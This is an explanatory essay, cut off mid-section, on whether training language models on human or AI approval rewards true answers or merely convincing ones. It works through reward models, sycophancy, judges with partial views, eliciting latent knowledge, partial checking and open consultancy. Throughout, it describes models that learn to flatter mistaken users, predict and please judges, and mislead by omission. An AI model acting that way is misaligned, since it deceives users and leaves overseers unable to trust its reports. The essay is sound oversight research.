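# Whether truthful answers are the cheapest route to human approval

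## How approval becomes a training target, and what "cheapest" means

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that generate text one small piece at a time. After initial training on huge quantities of text, a model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions well. Companies then train it to do so, and human approval is one of the main tools they use. People compare or grade the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answer that people rated higher. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

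People approve of correct answers, but also of wrong answers that look correct to them. The dispute is over whether a model trained for approval learns to tell the truth, because that is the easiest way to win approval, or learns to say whatever convinces. Here the *answerer* is the model that gives the answers, the *judge* is the person or model that approves or rejects them, and *approval* is the score or choice the judge gives.

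### The training loop

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. It fine-tunes a pre-trained model on examples of ideal responses. It then has the model write responses to a prompt, rates them, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

People cannot rate every answer that such a process consumes, so a second model, the reward model, usually stands in for them. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, raters look at two outputs and pick the better one, since the numerical scores people hand out tend to be inconsistent. Developers then train the reward model to agree with those picks. If the raters preferred answer y to answer y′ on prompt x, the standard quantity to minimise is

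−log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the reward model puts the preferred answer two points ahead, this loss is about 0.13. If it puts the preferred answer two points behind, the loss is about 2.13, and training corrects the scores. The truth of y appears nowhere in the formula. It matters only so far as it moved the raters.

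The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the raters' choices as noisy and possibly conflicting evidence about a hidden measure of quality. More data averages out random noise but does not correct a mistake that most raters share, so the reward model will learn that mistake too.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a simpler version of the loop, in which developers generate several answers to each prompt, score them with a reward model and train on the highest-scoring ones. Approval also affects release decisions after training. Before deciding whether to release a model, OpenAI shows it to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side preferences and how much they use it.

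Training can reward more than approval. OpenAI lists correctness, safety and whether users like the answers among the things it rewards. When a program can check the result, as with code that must pass tests, the score doesn't have to depend on anyone's opinion. The dispute is about the many questions whose answers can't be checked this way.

### Who judges, and what they can see

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) draws on leaked documents to describe contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. For each prompt, the rater sums up in a sentence what the user wanted, then compares four responses and grades each from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve), according to Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*. Raters pay extra attention to medical, legal or financial answers that lack sources. They also see a summary of the user's past interactions,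 as IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* reported. Raters flag obvious factual mistakes but otherwise do not assess accuracy, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, which infers that other teams probably handle it.

Raters also have little time. Casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing* (2025) reproduces a Guardian report in which one rater of Google's Gemini said her time per task fell from 30 minutes to 15, during which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response. Another rater in the same text had dozens of tasks a day at ten minutes each. Raters don't always know the subject, either. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a report that Google had told a contractor to stop letting raters skip prompts outside their expertise. Google disputes that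 the ratings directly shape its models. Its spokesperson, quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, described them as a way to measure how well its systems work.

Unlike a rater, a user knows why she is asking and may later learn what happened when she followed the advice. But she usually asks because she does not know the answer, and a thumbs-up takes a second. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please.

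AI judges include reward models and general-purpose language models prompted to grade answers. They are fast and do not tire, but Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that their quality varies with the model and the prompting technique. The designer decides what information they get. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the setup with the least information gives the judge only the problem and the proposed answer. AI judges also have biases. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that the order and length of arguments influenced their AI judges, so they ran each debate twice with the order swapped and set strict word limits.

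### True answers and honest answers

*Truthful AI* (2021) distinguished three properties: a system is truthful if what it states is true, honest if it believes what it states, and undeluded if what it believes is true. An honest system with mistaken beliefs will state falsehoods, but these are errors, not lies. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) adopted a definition of a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and is intended to make the listener accept it.

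Applying this to a language model requires a way to establish what the model believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that honesty has no working definition where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses to be true. Ren and colleagues used consistency to infer belief. They first gave each model a task that offered it a reason to misstate a fact, then asked about the same fact several times in neutral terms and took a steady answer as its belief. They counted a statement that contradicted that belief as a lie. Across 27 models, factual accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while the honesty score fell (−0.60). Those models have since been replaced, so the figures are no guide to current systems, but they show that a model can know more without being more likely to report what it knows.

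Approval training can produce falsehoods even when neither the company nor the judge wants them and the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. Suppose a model misreads a document and gives a wrong answer in good faith, and the judge likes it. The update makes answers of that kind more common. After many such updates, the model may believe the wrong answer, or it may represent the right one internally and still give the wrong one, and it would get the same score in both cases.

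Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that feedback can depend only on what the evaluator observes. In one of their examples, a model learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's verdicts. It might learn to predict whether the code is correct, or what the engineer would conclude. Both strategies get full marks as long as the engineer makes no mistakes, but they label code differently when its bugs are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

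### Convincingness: c_T and c_F

For a given question and judge, c_T is the approval that the best available case for the true answer would get, and c_F is the approval that the best available case for a false answer would get. The best available case is the most persuasive one the answerer can produce, using whatever wording, quotation and layout help. A question usually has many false answers, and c_F is the approval for the most convincing one.

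#### Example: the unread lease

A tenant uploads a forty-page lease she has not read and asks whether she can move out in June at no extra cost. She cannot, because clause 14 allows notice only after twelve months and a schedule at the back sets a fee for leaving earlier. A false answer would be that thirty days' written notice is enough.

Suppose that 60 in 100 such tenants would approve of the best version of the true answer, and 75 in 100 would approve of the best version of the false one, which is shorter and more welcome. Then c_T is 0.60 and c_F is 0.75. The values might be 0.80 and 0.55 for paid raters who have ten minutes and the lease open, and 0.95 and 0.05 for housing lawyers.

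The lease is the same in all three cases, so how convincing an answer is depends on the judge's time, access and expertise as well as on the answer itself. The two numbers don't have to add up to one, because a judge who sees one answer at a time may approve of either.

If training fully maximised approval, the answerer would give the true answer wherever c_T exceeds c_F and the false one wherever c_F is higher. Much of the experimental work measures some version of the gap between the two. A common set-up is consultancy, in which one model argues to a judge for an assigned answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) presents consultancy as a simplified form of RLHF oversight. A chatbot chooses its own answer, however, so a closer analogue is open consultancy, in which the model picks which answer to argue for, as in *On scalable oversight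 with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024).

### Three senses of "cheap"

c_T and c_F measure what an answer earns. "Cheapest" also refers to what it costs to get there, and people in this dispute use the word for at least three different costs.

The "cheapest" answer can mean the one that is easiest for training to find. Training can reinforce only answers that the model already produces occasionally. If the model samples four answers per prompt and 5% of its answers to questions about a lease reflect a careful reading, then fewer than one in five of those prompts will produce a careful answer. Frequency also affects how fast training reinforces an answer. In a simple model of the update, the probability of each kind of answer grows in proportion to its current frequency multiplied by the amount by which its approval exceeds the average.

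Even with the paid rater above, who finds the truth more convincing, a false answer can gain faster early in training if the model produces it more often. For example, if the true answer makes up 5% of samples with approval 0.80, the false one 60% with approval 0.55, and poor answers the remaining 35% with approval 0.30, the average approval is 0.475. Each answer's gain is its share of samples times its approval above that average, which is 0.05 × 0.325, or about 0.016, for the true answer and 0.60 × 0.075, or 0.045, for the false one. The false answer therefore gains nearly three times as fast at first. The true answer would eventually overtake it if training continued long enough and the model kept producing the true answer often enough to learn from it, but a real run may stop before that.

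**Easy to produce.** The true answer about the lease requires finding two passages far apart in the document and combining them with the tenant's start date, while the false one requires only a general idea of what leases tend to contain. A true answer can also be easier to produce than a false one. If the tenant asks whether she may keep a dog and clause 9 forbids pets, copying clause 9 takes less work than inventing an exception.

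**Easy to defend under questioning.** If the tenant asks which clause allows thirty days' notice, someone defending the false answer has to misread a real clause or make one up, while someone defending the true answer can point to the text of the lease. This advantage depends on how closely the tenant checks, because a tenant who asks for the clause but never opens the lease will accept an invented one.

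An answer can be cheap in one of these senses but not in another. A long mathematical proof is laborious to produce but easy to defend to anyone who can check the steps. A made-up statistic takes no effort to produce but can't be defended once somebody looks for the source. A popular misconception may be cheap in all three senses when the judge shares it, since it appears often in the model's training text and the judge will not think to question it. A true conclusion that depends on how several clauses and a statute interact can be hard to defend because it is accurate, since each follow-up question needs a longer explanation, which a hurried judge may mistake for evasion.

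### The QuALITY reading test

Several of the experiments on this topic use *QuALITY*, a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles that average about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built it to test whether language models could understand long texts. Each question has four options. For example, the correct answer to a question about what a character named Russell fears most is being lost and alone.

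Hired writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, wrote the questions and earned bonuses for difficult ones. One group of annotators had only 45 seconds with the text and the options, enough to skim or run a keyword search. Another group read the whole text with no time limit. The questions that most of the timed group got wrong form the HARD subset, about half the total. New readers with the full text later scored 93.5% overall and 89.1% on the HARD subset, so the questions can be answered from the text.

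Later researchers turned this reading test into a test of judging. In Khan and colleagues' version, the judge never sees the story. It sees only a HARD question, two options (the correct one and the most tempting wrong one), and arguments from models that have read the whole text. The models can quote the story, and a software tool marks each quotation that matches it. The judge can therefore trust that a marked passage exists, but cannot see what surrounds it. Without any arguments, human judges picked the right option 60% of the time and AI judges 48%, which is close to chance. An AI judge that could read the story reached 92.5%.

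The design suits the dispute well because researchers know the right answer and the judge does not. They can have a model argue for each option in turn and count how often the judge agrees, which directly estimates c_T and c_F. However, the models' advantage here is access to a text, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that an answerer might have other kinds of advantage over its judge. The QuALITY results apply fairly naturally to the tenant and her unread lease, but they are weaker evidence about questions where the judge could have all the material and still not follow it.

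### The four positions

The argument against truth is that approval training selects for whatever convinces the judge, so wherever judges err in ways the answerer can learn, it will drift towards convincing falsehoods. The partial-checking reply is that when a judge verifies some claims and trusts the rest, true claims are the safest to make because they are the easiest to defend. Supporters of debate argue that if two models argue against each other before a judge, the one with the true answer can expose the other's mistakes and will tend to win. The reply from later discovery is that false answers eventually fail in use, and the resulting complaints and corrections will lower the reward for giving them.

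## The argument that approval rewards convincing answers over true ones

The argument rests on three claims: an answer's reward depends only on what the judge perceives, judges make systematic mistakes, and training makes a model more likely to do whatever earns the highest reward. If all three hold, then whenever the most convincing answer to a question is false (c_F exceeds c_T), training pushes the model towards it.

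Approval almost certainly depends on what the judge perceives, because two answers that look identical to the judge get the same score, however different they really are.

There is good evidence that judges' mistakes follow patterns. Order and length swayed the AI judges in Khan and colleagues' study. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study a model's tendency to endorse what the user already believes. They cite an earlier finding that people tend to prefer responses that match the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. They suggest this happens because agreement feels supportive and because a rater may share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions matter much, the bias should be strongest when users rate answers to their own prompts, as they do when they give a chatbot a thumbs-up. They did not test this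 conjecture.

The claim about training is only approximately true. Training reinforces answers that the model happens to produce, and companies stop it early or penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. How strongly training optimises for approval is therefore also an empirical question, and the answer can determine whether training on approval makes answers better or worse.

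### A rare wrong answer that training can find

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example of how this can happen. A model has three possible answers to a prompt. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature, which raters reward even though it does not make the answer better.

| Answer | True quality | Spurious feature | Reward | Starting share |
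|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 49% |
| Middling | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 49% |
| Worst | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 2% |

The worst answer has the highest reward, but only by a small margin, and the model rarely gives it. A developer who compared reward with quality on the model's ordinary output would find a correlation of about 0.88 and probably be satisfied with the reward.

Gans uses a standard description of RLHF, in which training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is a number λ multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A large λ keeps the model close to its starting point, and a small λ lets it chase reward. The solution is

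new share of an answer ∝ starting share × exp(reward / λ)

The worst answer catches up with the best one when 0.02 × exp(0.64/λ) equals 0.49 × exp(0.62/λ). That happens at λ = 0.02 / ln(24.5), or about 0.006. The formula gives these results for weaker and stronger training (shares are rounded):

| λ | Best | Middling | Worst | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
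| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 92% | 2% | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |

Average reward rises in every row. Average quality rises at first, because mild training mostly replaces the middling answer with the best one. It peaks near λ = 0.035 and drops below its starting value at about 0.008. Mild training on a flawed reward can therefore improve a model a lot, if the developer stops in time. But the reward keeps rising after quality starts to fall, so the developer needs some other measure of quality to know when to stop.

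The figure of 0.006 applies only to this example, since multiplying every reward by ten would also multiply the threshold by ten. In general, the threshold is the difference in reward divided by the logarithm of how many times more common the best answer is than the worst at the start. Because of the logarithm, rarity gives less protection than one might expect. If the worst answer were a hundred times rarer, at 0.02% of samples, the threshold would fall only to about 0.0026, so training would need to be about two and a half times as strong.

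Real training depends on samples, however, and an answer that makes up one sample in five thousand may never appear. If a developer draws several samples from the same three answers and keeps only the one with the highest reward, average quality rises to 0.844 with four draws. The worst answer becomes the most common choice only at 35 draws, when it is more likely than not to appear at least once.

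In favour of approval, Gans also proves that if the reward equals true quality, this kind of training never lowers average quality, however strong the training. All the damage in the example comes from the spurious feature.

### When agreement with a false belief becomes more common

Shapira and colleagues turn this kind of example into a general condition. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and they divide the model's possible responses into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. Using the same description of RLHF, with β standing for 1/λ, they show that training changes the share of agreeing responses by

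p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

p is the share of responses that agreed before training. m₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) over the agreeing responses, m₀ is the same average over the correcting ones, and Z is a positive number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

Weak training makes agreeing responses more common if they get a higher reward on average than other responses. When training is strong, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest rewards, so a few agreeing responses with very high scores can reverse the result. Gans's example shows this reversal if we count the best answer as true and the other two as false. The false answers have an average reward of 0.49, against 0.62 for the true one, so weak training makes them rarer. But one false answer scores 0.64, and once training is strong enough that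 λ falls to about 0.006, false answers are more common than they were before training.

The factor p × (1 − p) also matters. If the original model almost always corrects a particular mistake, p is close to zero, so the factor is too, and moderate training changes little. A model that reliably gives the correct answer is therefore harder to push into sycophancy than one that gives it inconsistently.

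The authors then trace the reward back to the raters. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting response, they take the probability that raters prefer the agreeing one and convert it to log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of a win divided by the probability of a loss. If the average over such pairs is positive, an ideal reward model will give agreeing responses a higher average reward. (The result assumes the usual logistic model of how raters choose.)

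Raters who usually have a slight preference for agreement can still train a truthful model, provided that they strongly prefer correction when the error is obvious. Suppose 55% of raters choose the agreeing response in each of nine comparisons, but only 10% choose it in a tenth. The first nine comparisons add up to about 1.8 in log-odds and the tenth contributes about −2.2, so the average is slightly negative and weak training favours correction.

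Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a mistaken user. They took factual questions and added the user's mistaken view, for example by having the user tentatively suggest a wrong answer. In another version, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

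They then tested whether this difference predicts the effect of selecting responses by reward. They sampled responses from a model that had not yet had RLHF and kept the one with the highest reward. Drawing more samples made the chosen response more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and more truthful on the others.

These results support the conditional argument that when reward and truth conflict, selection follows reward. They also count against the stronger claim some people draw from it, that approval training favours flattery in general, since it favoured correction on most of these prompts. The percentages may not apply to commercial systems, whose reward models are private, and the researchers produced the responses by instructing a model to agree or to correct.

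One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief, and the paper derives the smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising. But to apply it, the developer must know which beliefs are false and recognise agreement even when it is only implied. When the judge cannot answer a question, the developer may not know the answer either.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

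More time or training might help a rater who falls for flattery. It won't help a judge who never sees the relevant evidence. Suppose an AI agent reconciles a shop's accounts, and the judge sees only the summary it writes at the end. Each job is either right or wrong, and the judge either approves it or rejects it. Then, counting each as a share of all jobs,

approval rate − success rate = wrong jobs approved − right jobs rejected

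Training might produce the agent with the highest possible success rate or the one with the highest possible approval rate. Unless one agent can have both, the approval rate minus the success rate must be larger for the second agent. The judge must therefore approve more wrong jobs from the second agent, reject fewer right ones, or both.

For example, the most successful agent might get 80 jobs in 100 right. The judge approves 70 of those and 5 of the 20 wrong ones, so the agent's approval rate is 75%. Another agent puts more effort into its summaries and gets only 70 jobs right, but the judge approves 68 of those and 22 of the 30 wrong ones. Training on approval selects the second agent because its approval rate is 90%, even though it gets 10 fewer jobs right.

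A theorem on RLHF with partial observation extends this to a judge who forms beliefs about what probably happened and rates the outcome accordingly. Researchers in this area use the term *deceptive inflation* when the judge comes to overestimate the agent's work more than before, whether or not the agent intends it. A fall in underestimation is harmless or even useful on its own, because good work gets the credit it deserves. It becomes a problem, called *overjustification*, when the agent gives up some real quality to get that credit, for instance by spending time on documentation that it needed for checking the figures.

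The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons from a judge who lacks some of the evidence but is otherwise competent. It describes the agent that would maximise approval but does not establish whether training would produce it. In principle, a developer with an accurate model of how the judge forms beliefs could correct for some of the distortion.

### Reporting the truth or predicting the judge

So far the argument has dealt with particular weaknesses, such as a liking for agreement. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) give a more general version in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the non-profit Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that controls the machinery of a building protecting a diamond. The system chooses its actions by predicting what a camera will show. Some plans lead to a picture of a safe diamond because the diamond is safe, and others because somebody has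 tampered with the camera.

To predict the picture correctly, the system must in some sense represent the tampering. The natural solution is to train an additional part of the model, called the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People supply the correct answers for simple cases where they can tell what happened. The hope is that the reporter will then answer truthfully in harder cases where people can't tell.

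"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* translates what the system represents about the world into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. In simple cases the two give the same answers. If a thief tampers with the camera so well that nobody could notice, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

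The direct translator never scores higher in training than the human simulator. People wrote the training answers, so a reporter that predicts those answers perfectly gets a perfect score. If people label 1,000 cases and make 20 mistakes, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator, which reports the truth, matches 980. If people make no mistakes, the two tie.

The same reasoning covers a chatbot, which could tell the tenant what her lease says or predict which answer she would approve of.

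For most of their report, Christiano and colleagues assume that the labels contain no errors. This makes honesty easier to obtain, but they still found no training method that guarantees it. Friedl and colleagues have since proved that no training strategy based only on an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even with perfect feedback. Honest agents could still be the usual outcome. When two policies earn the same reward, something other than the reward must determine which one training produces, and most of the case for optimism concerns what that might be.

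### Whether the truthful policy is easier to learn

One hope is that training will settle on the truthful policy because it is simpler. A direct translator only needs to map each human concept to something the system already represents, whereas a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason from what they see. Developers could strengthen this tendency by adding a penalty for complexity to the training objective.

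Christiano and colleagues accept that this would often help, but they give a case where it fails. The human simulator only has to be as complicated as human reasoning. The direct translator has to convert the system's picture of the world into the human one, which can become more complicated as the two pictures diverge. Translation is easy if the system represents the world as objects and people, but if it uses molecules, atoms or fields, working out how many people are in a room takes a long chain of definitions. At some point it becomes simpler to predict what a person would say. They admit that the physics example is unrealistic, but they expect other mismatches between human and machine concepts to have a similar effect.

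A more promising version of the same idea is to penalise computing time, which might favour truthful answers. To answer a question, the human simulator must reason through what a person would conclude, while the direct translator can look up something the system has already worked out. The penalty fails if the training cases require only easy reasoning, because the simulator's extra work is then small and fixed, while translation gets slower as the system's model of the world grows. The paper does not rule out that a cleverly designed set of hard cases could make honesty the faster policy, and leaves this for further research.

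Another proposal is to compare answers across similar cases. Suppose two break-ins are nearly identical, but the tampering is obvious in one and invisible to people in the other. A reporter that mentions only the obvious tampering looks suspicious. Keeping a false story consistent over many such pairs takes work, so answering honestly might become the easiest way to pass. The authors reply that a dishonest reporter only has to be consistent on checks that people can carry out, and that it may find an easy way to do that. They call their argument on this point far from watertight. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a similar reply to a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator could use the system's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the stories that fit the video.

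These counterexamples are weaker than they may seem. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" looks for methods that work in the worst conceivable case, so one imaginable failure rules a method out. The report does not claim that such failures are likely, and it gives Christiano's estimate of perhaps 50% that a worst-case solution exists. Its plan for dealing with a powerful system at short notice would be to train several reporters in different ways and take an alarm from any one of them seriously.

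Another difficulty arises when the labels contain mistakes, because the truthful policy then fits them less well than the human simulator does. Its simplicity has to outweigh that worse fit, not just break a tie. We can roughly compare the two policies by counting the bits needed to describe each one together with the labels it gets wrong. Suppose the human simulator takes 10,000 more bits to describe, and each predictable mistake by the judge adds 5 bits to the truthful policy's total. The truthful policy then has the smaller total until the judge has made 2,000 such mistakes. If 2% of labels are wrong in predictable ways, that happens after 100,000 labels. The simulator's extra description length stays fixed as labels are added, so enough predictable mistakes will eventually give it the smaller total.

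A model could also tell the truth in general but learn a few exceptions, such as agreeing with confident users or adding impressive detail when the judge can't check it. These exceptions are simple to describe and could bring most of the reward that fully simulating the judge would. So even if honesty is much simpler than simulation, honesty with a few exceptions may be nearly as simple and bring more reward.

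### Whether pretraining already supplies an honest character

Before anyone rates their answers, language models have learned to continue text by many kinds of writer, including careful experts, flatterers and liars. The diamond example leaves this out, which makes it look as if training builds a policy from nothing. On one view, approval training mostly selects among these characters and strengthens some of them. If a character who honestly tries to help is common at the start and gets most of the reward, it will come to dominate. An occasional reward for a misleading answer won't matter much, because the honest character will already be well established.

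This view has some support, because models turn out fairly well. Raters complain of unclear instructions and impossible deadlines, and if every error they made taught the model to deceive, one might expect chatbots to be far worse than they are. The view also challenges the assumption that training finds the policy with the highest reward. A training update strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded answer, so if the honest character wrote nearly all the answers, it gets nearly all the reinforcement. Deception that would earn more reward is not reinforced if the model never tries it.

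Most of these rewards, however, strengthen both policies. When the judge correctly approves a true answer, the approval reinforces telling the truth and saying what the judge wants to hear equally. Only when the judge is wrong do the rewards differ, and then they strengthen only the judge-pleasing policy. The usefulness of current models doesn't show which policy they have learned, because both would give good answers wherever the judge can recognise one. The judge-pleasing policy also may not start out rare, since most of what a model learns in pretraining is to predict what a person would say.

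The honest character does have a head start, and Gans's formula shows how much that could help if we apply it to shares of characters instead of shares of answers. Suppose the honest character begins with 90% and earns an average approval of 0.90, while the judge-pleasing one begins with 10% and earns 0.95. At λ = 0.1, the honest character keeps about 85%. At λ = 0.02, which represents stronger training, it falls to about 42%. The head start therefore protects honesty under light training, but strong enough training overcomes it.

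The formula may be too pessimistic because it assumes that training can move probability freely between the two characters. In a real network, rewarding honesty in thousands of easy cases may create a general habit that carries over to hard ones. But habits of pleasing the judge can spread in the same way, so the formula may also be too optimistic. We can't determine which will happen from the formula or the diamond example, because it depends on how networks generalise.

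### Whether the judge's errors are noise

Defenders of approval training also point out that models can learn well despite many errors in their training labels. This is true when the errors are random. If a judge gives the wrong verdict on a random 30% of answers, true answers win approval 70% of the time and false ones 30%, so telling the truth is still the best policy.

A second judge might also be wrong 30% of the time, but always on the same kinds of question. A truthful model again gets 70% approval. A model that learns to recognise those questions, and gives the false answers the judge prefers on them, gets 100%. The two judges are equally accurate, but only the first trains a truthful model. Collecting more verdicts from the second judge makes the problem worse, because the model gets more chances to learn where the judge is wrong.

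The selection argument therefore depends less on how often judges err than on whether the model can predict their errors. A model can't predict a rater's lapse of attention late on a Friday, because nothing in the prompt reveals it. Systematic errors are also partly unpredictable when there are many judges who differ in what they know and how they check. A model that can't tell which judge it faces may do better by reporting what it knows than by guessing what will get past that judge. A more capable model can guess better, so it may be able to exploit errors that earlier models couldn't predict.

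Some patterns are easy for any model to use. For example, in the prompts that Shapira and colleagues studied, the user states the mistaken belief outright, so the prompt itself shows what the user would like to hear.

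## The reply that truth is easiest to defend when checking is partial

Most judges reveal less about themselves than a user who states her mistaken belief. A rater with ten minutes to check an answer about a forty-page lease may look up clause 14, the schedule of fees, or nothing, and the model has to answer before the rater chooses. The partial-checking reply is that a true answer passes whichever check the judge makes, while a false one passes only if the judge looks somewhere else. If the model can't predict what the judge will miss, every falsehood is a risk, so the truth is safer and training should favor it.

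On this view, the judge has to check enough of what she reads, in places the model can't predict, to make falsehoods lose more approval than they gain. She doesn't need to check most of it or be able to answer the question herself.

### How much checking is enough

Suppose that a judge who checked nothing would approve of a false answer 90% of the time and of the true answer 60% of the time. The actual judge checks each supporting claim with probability 10%, independently of the others, and rejects any answer in which she finds a falsehood. If the false answer rests on one false claim, its approval rate is 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%, still higher than the true answer's. If it rests on four, its approval rate is 0.90 × 0.90⁴, or about 59%, slightly lower than the true answer's.

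In general, a false answer with k false claims earns

u × (1 − q)^k

where u is its approval without any checks and q is the chance that the judge checks a given claim. The table shows the result for u = 0.90. The true answer earns 0.60 throughout.

| False claims | Judge checks 5% | Judge checks 10% | Judge checks 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
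| 8 | just under 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

This judge would have to check more than a third of all claims for a single false claim to leave the model worse off. If the judge checks fewer, the argument that truth is easiest to defend depends on falsehoods that need other falsehoods to support them. A model that tells the tenant thirty days' notice is enough may also have to misreport clause 14, deny that there is a fee and explain away the schedule that sets it. Each follow-up question can add another false claim, so questioning helps even when the judge rarely checks the answers.

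Checks can also raise approval of the truth, which the example leaves out. Suppose the true answer has four supporting claims, and the judge's approval rises to 80% if she checks at least one of them and finds it correct. The true answer then scores about 0.67, so a falsehood with three false claims, at 0.66, no longer beats it. A developer could instead punish falsehoods more heavily. If a caught falsehood scored −2.1 instead of zero, a falsehood with a single false claim would only match the true answer's score in the original example at the 10% checking rate.

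However, the answerer has some choice over how many false claims to make. A bare assertion may convince few people, while an elaborate story gives the judge more chances to catch it. Suppose that, without checks, an answer with one false claim would win 60% approval, one with two would win 75% and one with four would win 90%. At a 10% checking rate, these fall to 54%, 61% and 59%. The most convincing false answer then has two false claims, and its approval, c_F, is 0.61 for this judge, which narrowly beats the truth.

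Some misleading answers contain no false claims. An answer could correctly quote every clause that favours the tenant and leave out the schedule of fees. It would pass any check of what it contains and keep its full 0.90.

Checking may also be concentrated among a few raters. If one rater in ten reads the whole lease and the other nine read none of it, each claim still has a 10% chance of being checked. But a false answer earns 0.81 whether it contains one false claim or forty, because nine raters in ten miss every false claim.

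#### Checks the answerer can predict

The example assumes that the model can't predict which claims the judge will check. If raters only look up claims that come with a number or a citation, a model that learns this can put its falsehoods elsewhere and keep the full 0.90. Partial knowledge also helps. If the model can find claims that the judge checks only 2% of the time, an answer with four false claims scores 0.83, and a truthful answer scores higher only when the false one contains at least twenty-one false claims.

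#### True answers that fail a check

The judge may open the lease, misread clause 14 and reject a true claim. Suppose this happens in a fifth of her checks on true claims, and the true answer makes four claims. Its approval falls from 0.60 to 0.55, below the 0.59 of the false answer with four false claims. The two were so close that an error rate of about 4% would have reversed their order. A true answer that depends on several clauses loses more approval, since each extra claim gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Heavier penalties make this worse, because they also fall on true answers that the judge wrongly rejects.

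### Letting the model choose its side

The same reasoning applies if a judge who does no checking still finds true answers more convincing for some other reason. In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed a way for people to use an AI system that knows more than they do and may be working against them. Under open consultancy, the model picks its own side and justifies it. The judge estimates how likely that side is to be right, and that estimate is the model's reward. After training, people ask the model to choose a side on a new question and take its choice as the answer.

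Roger argues that letting an untrustworthy system choose what people will believe is less naive than it might seem, because training constrains its choice. If the model knows how convincing each case would be, it maximises its reward by arguing for the truth whenever c_T exceeds c_F, even if it would prefer to mislead. When the two are equal, the reward does not constrain the model, and a hostile one will give the wrong answer every time. Ordinary consultancy, which assigns sides at random, would still be right half the time, but so would a coin toss by anyone who knew the two were equal.

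*Open consultancy* points out that in chatbot training, by contrast, the reward model may already have learned the right answer from its own training and score accordingly. That makes chatbots look easier to supervise than they would be on questions nobody knows the answer to.

#### A judge with unpredictable tastes

Roger uses simple models to show how truth could win even when the judge is bad at recognising it. In one, the convincingness of each case is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the mean is ε for the true case and −ε for the false one. ε is much smaller than σ, so the truth has a slight average advantage and the judge's reaction to any particular case is mostly noise. The model can't predict the noise, the noise is independent between the two sides, and hearing both sides together doesn't change how convincing either is. Roger calls these assumptions somewhat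 unrealistic.

If two models debate before this judge, the more convincing case wins, but it is the true one only slightly more than half the time (about 56% when ε is a tenth of σ). A model trained by open consultancy has to choose its side without knowing how the noise will affect each case, so it does best to choose the side that is more convincing on average. That is always the true side, so the model can be right every time even with this judge.

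Training can detect an advantage this small because it averages over many verdicts. In this example, with about 200 verdicts on each kind of answer, the difference in average approval would be twice its standard error.

#### A judge who reads only Spanish

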